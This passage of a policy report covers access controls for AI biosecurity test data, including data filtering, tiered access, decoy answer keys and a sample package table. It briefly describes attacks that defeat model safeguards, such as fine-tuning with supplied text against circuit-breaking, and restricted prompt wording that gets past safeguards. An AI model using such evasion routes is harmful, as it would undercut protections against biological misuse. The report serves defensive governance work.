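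Later work suggests that developers can increase the resistance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training text and also suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone. It is less clear whether such results apply to protein and genome models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls this an open question and sets out to measure how much computing it takes to restore a protein model's lost abilities.

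The finding most relevant to test data is that filtered models did well on an open-book exam. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then gave each tested model the summary that contained the answer. Circuit-breaking, which disrupts a trained model's handling of harmful text, stopped models from doing well. But no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with the supplied text.

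A model with no training in dangerous biology might therefore still be able to explain a leaked answer key. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a document can usually read it without a model, so the finding is less alarming for public papers. A private answer key is a greater concern because a search would not find it, and a beginner might need help to understand it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that, as far as is known, nobody has directly tested whether a large model without this training is worse at finding such material on its own.

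### Objections to tiered access

Tiered access could slow the response to an outbreak. On January 10, 2020, scientists shared the first genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, before most governments had begun to respond. Companies had chosen vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic that March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the upper Biosecurity Data Levels might have covered early research on how the virus enters cells and evades antibodies. The *Science* proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exemption for newly discovered human viruses, which the Board could later withdraw, would be faster, but it would release data on a virus when people have the fewest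 defences against it.

Poorer countries might lose access to information they need. WHO considers shared pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, and some experts warn that restrictions would harm international cooperation. Checks on users also tend to favour people at wealthy, established institutions, a concern that several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and argue that an online tool may help a laboratory without powerful computers more than a free download would. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure computing platform that small laboratories could afford to use.

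These measures would reduce the cost of access, but institutions in rich countries would still decide who gets it. In a *Scaling Laws* interview summarised by Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed the importance of American leadership, since most of the data at the higher levels comes from the United States. That would make American rules more effective, but it could also revive the fear of American control that surrounded the failed 2012 plan for vetted readers. Carter and Butchello accept that some foreign scientists might not use a platform run by the US government.

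The levels might also protect the wrong data. They are based on the assumption that a dangerous model would need functional data, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* also describes the need for such data as a current barrier. But some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If sequences are enough, the exemption for existing data would leave much of the necessary material in public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the system would then need revision. They present the levels as hypotheses for further testing and want the Board to revisit the details regularly. This approach suits a research programme better than a law, because scientists would have to comply with the restrictions while others tested whether they worked.

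*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, reports that those committees took years to recognise the value of open-source software, and that most would still give little credit for a tool released under restrictions. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders help pay for hosting restricted tools, which would cover some of the cost but would not make up for the lost credit.

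### What changes for AI test data

The Biosecurity Data Levels, as written, would leave most AI test data unrestricted. The upper levels cover viral sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, so a written question or answer would fall into BDL-0. That makes sense for training data, since a few hundred answers would teach a large model very little biology. But those answers might teach a person something dangerous, and they would be enough to spoil the test. Some output from tests of AI agents, such as a finished design, might belong at a higher level.

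RAND's forms suit test data better because they cover what a reader could do with a finding. The two forms take about an hour and a half to complete, far less time than getting an export licence. However, RAND's process may call for removing the methods when the risk is intermediate, whereas in an AI test the answers are more likely to be dangerous. A developer that used the process would also be judging its own product, so someone outside the company should settle disputes.

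A trusted research environment is harder to set up for an AI test because the evaluator wants to keep the questions from the developer, and the developer wants to keep the model from the evaluator. The developer's computers receive every question if the evaluator uses the developer's online service, but someone might steal the model if the developer hands it over. Hardware that hides each side's files from the other might eventually help, but it would have to overcome the problems that Bloomfield and colleagues describe. A simpler substitute is a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions or train on them.

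Another proposed safeguard, planting fake data as decoys, could work well for tests. An evaluator could put a few distinctive wrong answers in each copy of the answer key. If a model later gave those answers, that would be strong evidence that someone had trained it on the key, and might show whose copy had leaked.

The closest working example comes from DNA screening. Companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and a study published in *Science* tested whether AI tools could help such sequences get past the checks. The study's team decided that some of its data and tools could be misused, and Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, then announced tiered access to them. Like many AI tests, the study showed where a safeguard had failed, so its records could help both people repairing the safeguard and people trying to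 get around it.

Carter and Butchello also describe an unnamed organisation that was considering tiers for similar material. It would check each reader's identity, connection to the life sciences and reason for asking, then have them sign an agreement that depended on which files they wanted. The organisation had already spent staff time on the plan and expected to spend more on each reader. It might also have to pay lawyers to write the agreements and deal with export controls.

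Deciding what to withhold can be difficult even for experts. In a discussion published by the National Academies, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said that the opinions of those reviewing a report on another screening test varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have too much influence, because authors tended to remove information until everyone was satisfied. Reviewers of AI test data could avoid this by identifying the passage that worries them, explaining how it could cause harm, and letting a majority decide.

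### A sample evaluation package

Suppose an American developer pays an outside nonprofit to test a new model. The nonprofit writes 300 questions, of which 280 are proxy questions and 20 concern hazardous knowledge directly. It also runs a week of red-teaming with American and foreign experts, and gives a federal agency a copy of the results. The nonprofit could use four levels of access:

- Open: anyone may read the file.
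- Registered: readers confirm their identity and affiliation and sign terms of use.
- Approved: readers also show a specific need, and a reviewer approves them by name.
- Supervised: approved readers see the file on its holder's computers and cannot copy it.

The table applies the five questions for judging a control to each part of the package. It is this report's own exercise, not part of any proposal, and nobody has tested it.

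| Part | Level of access | Who decides, and how fast | Foreign experts | Main risk of exposure | Cost of withholding it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Registered for proxies, approved for the 20 hazardous ones | The nonprofit, within days | Yes, after an export check of the hazardous ones | They enter a model's training data | Outsiders cannot find badly written questions | Contract, plus an export licence if needed |
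| Answer keys | Registered for proxies, supervised for hazardous ones | The nonprofit and an outside reviewer, within a week | Yes, but some may need a licence | A reader copies the key, or someone requests an agency's copy | Wrong answers go unnoticed | Contract, an export licence if needed, and a FOIA exemption for an agency's copy |
| Prompts | Open for standard instructions, approved for wording that defeats a safeguard | The developer, within days, with an appeal to the outside reviewer | Yes, after an export check | Someone posts the wording before the developer fixes the fault | Others cannot repeat the test | Contract, plus an export licence if needed |
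| Transcripts | Supervised, with redacted extracts for registered readers | The outside reviewer, within a week | Yes, but some may need a licence | Stored copies at the developer, the nonprofit or the agency | Readers cannot tell whether the model reasoned or looked up the answer | Contract, an export licence if needed, and a FOIA exemption for an agency's copy |
| Scoring notes | Open, with any hazardous or reusable answers removed | The nonprofit, before the test | Yes | An example reveals an answer | Nobody can compare scores | None needed, if the contract allows publication |
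| Aggregate scores | Open | The nonprofit, with no veto for the developer | Yes | A score draws attention to a poorly guarded model | The public cannot judge the developer's claims | None needed, if the contract protects the right to publish |

The proxy questions are at the registered level because outsiders find faults that the question writers miss. Because WMDP's biology questions were public, O'Brien and colleagues were able to discover that a model could score 46 percent on them just by choosing the longest answer, far better than random guessing. Registration would let other researchers make similar checks and would make the questions less likely to end up in a model's training data. WMDP's developers already require registration for a collection of biology papers that accompanies the benchmark.

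Judd warns that individually harmless records may together reveal a pathogen's characteristics, and the answers to several proxy tests could pose a similar problem. If the owners of different tests shared a list of who had registered for each, they could notice someone collecting all of them. They would have to tell registrants about the list. One person told Carter and Butchello that some scientists already worry that giving their names will expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

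A contract is the most practical legal basis because the developer and the nonprofit own the files and can agree on terms before the test starts. It would not replace an export licence, although the proposed safe harbour could cover some foreign readers. The agency might mark its copy as CUI, but it would still need an exemption to refuse a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request for that copy, probably the one for confidential commercial information.

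The weakest point is the decision that only 20 questions are hazardous. Another panel might choose five or 50, which would change how much work the system created. Two panels could sort the same questions separately before the nonprofit gave anyone access. If they disagreed often, the nonprofit would need clearer criteria.

The contract should also specify when each restriction ends. The nonprofit could publish the proxy questions and their answers once it retires the test. It could release the wording that defeated a safeguard after the developer fixes the fault and the nonprofit confirms that the wording no longer works on that model or others. The restriction on the hazardous answers has no natural end date, so the outside reviewer could reconsider them each year and release any that have become common knowledge.
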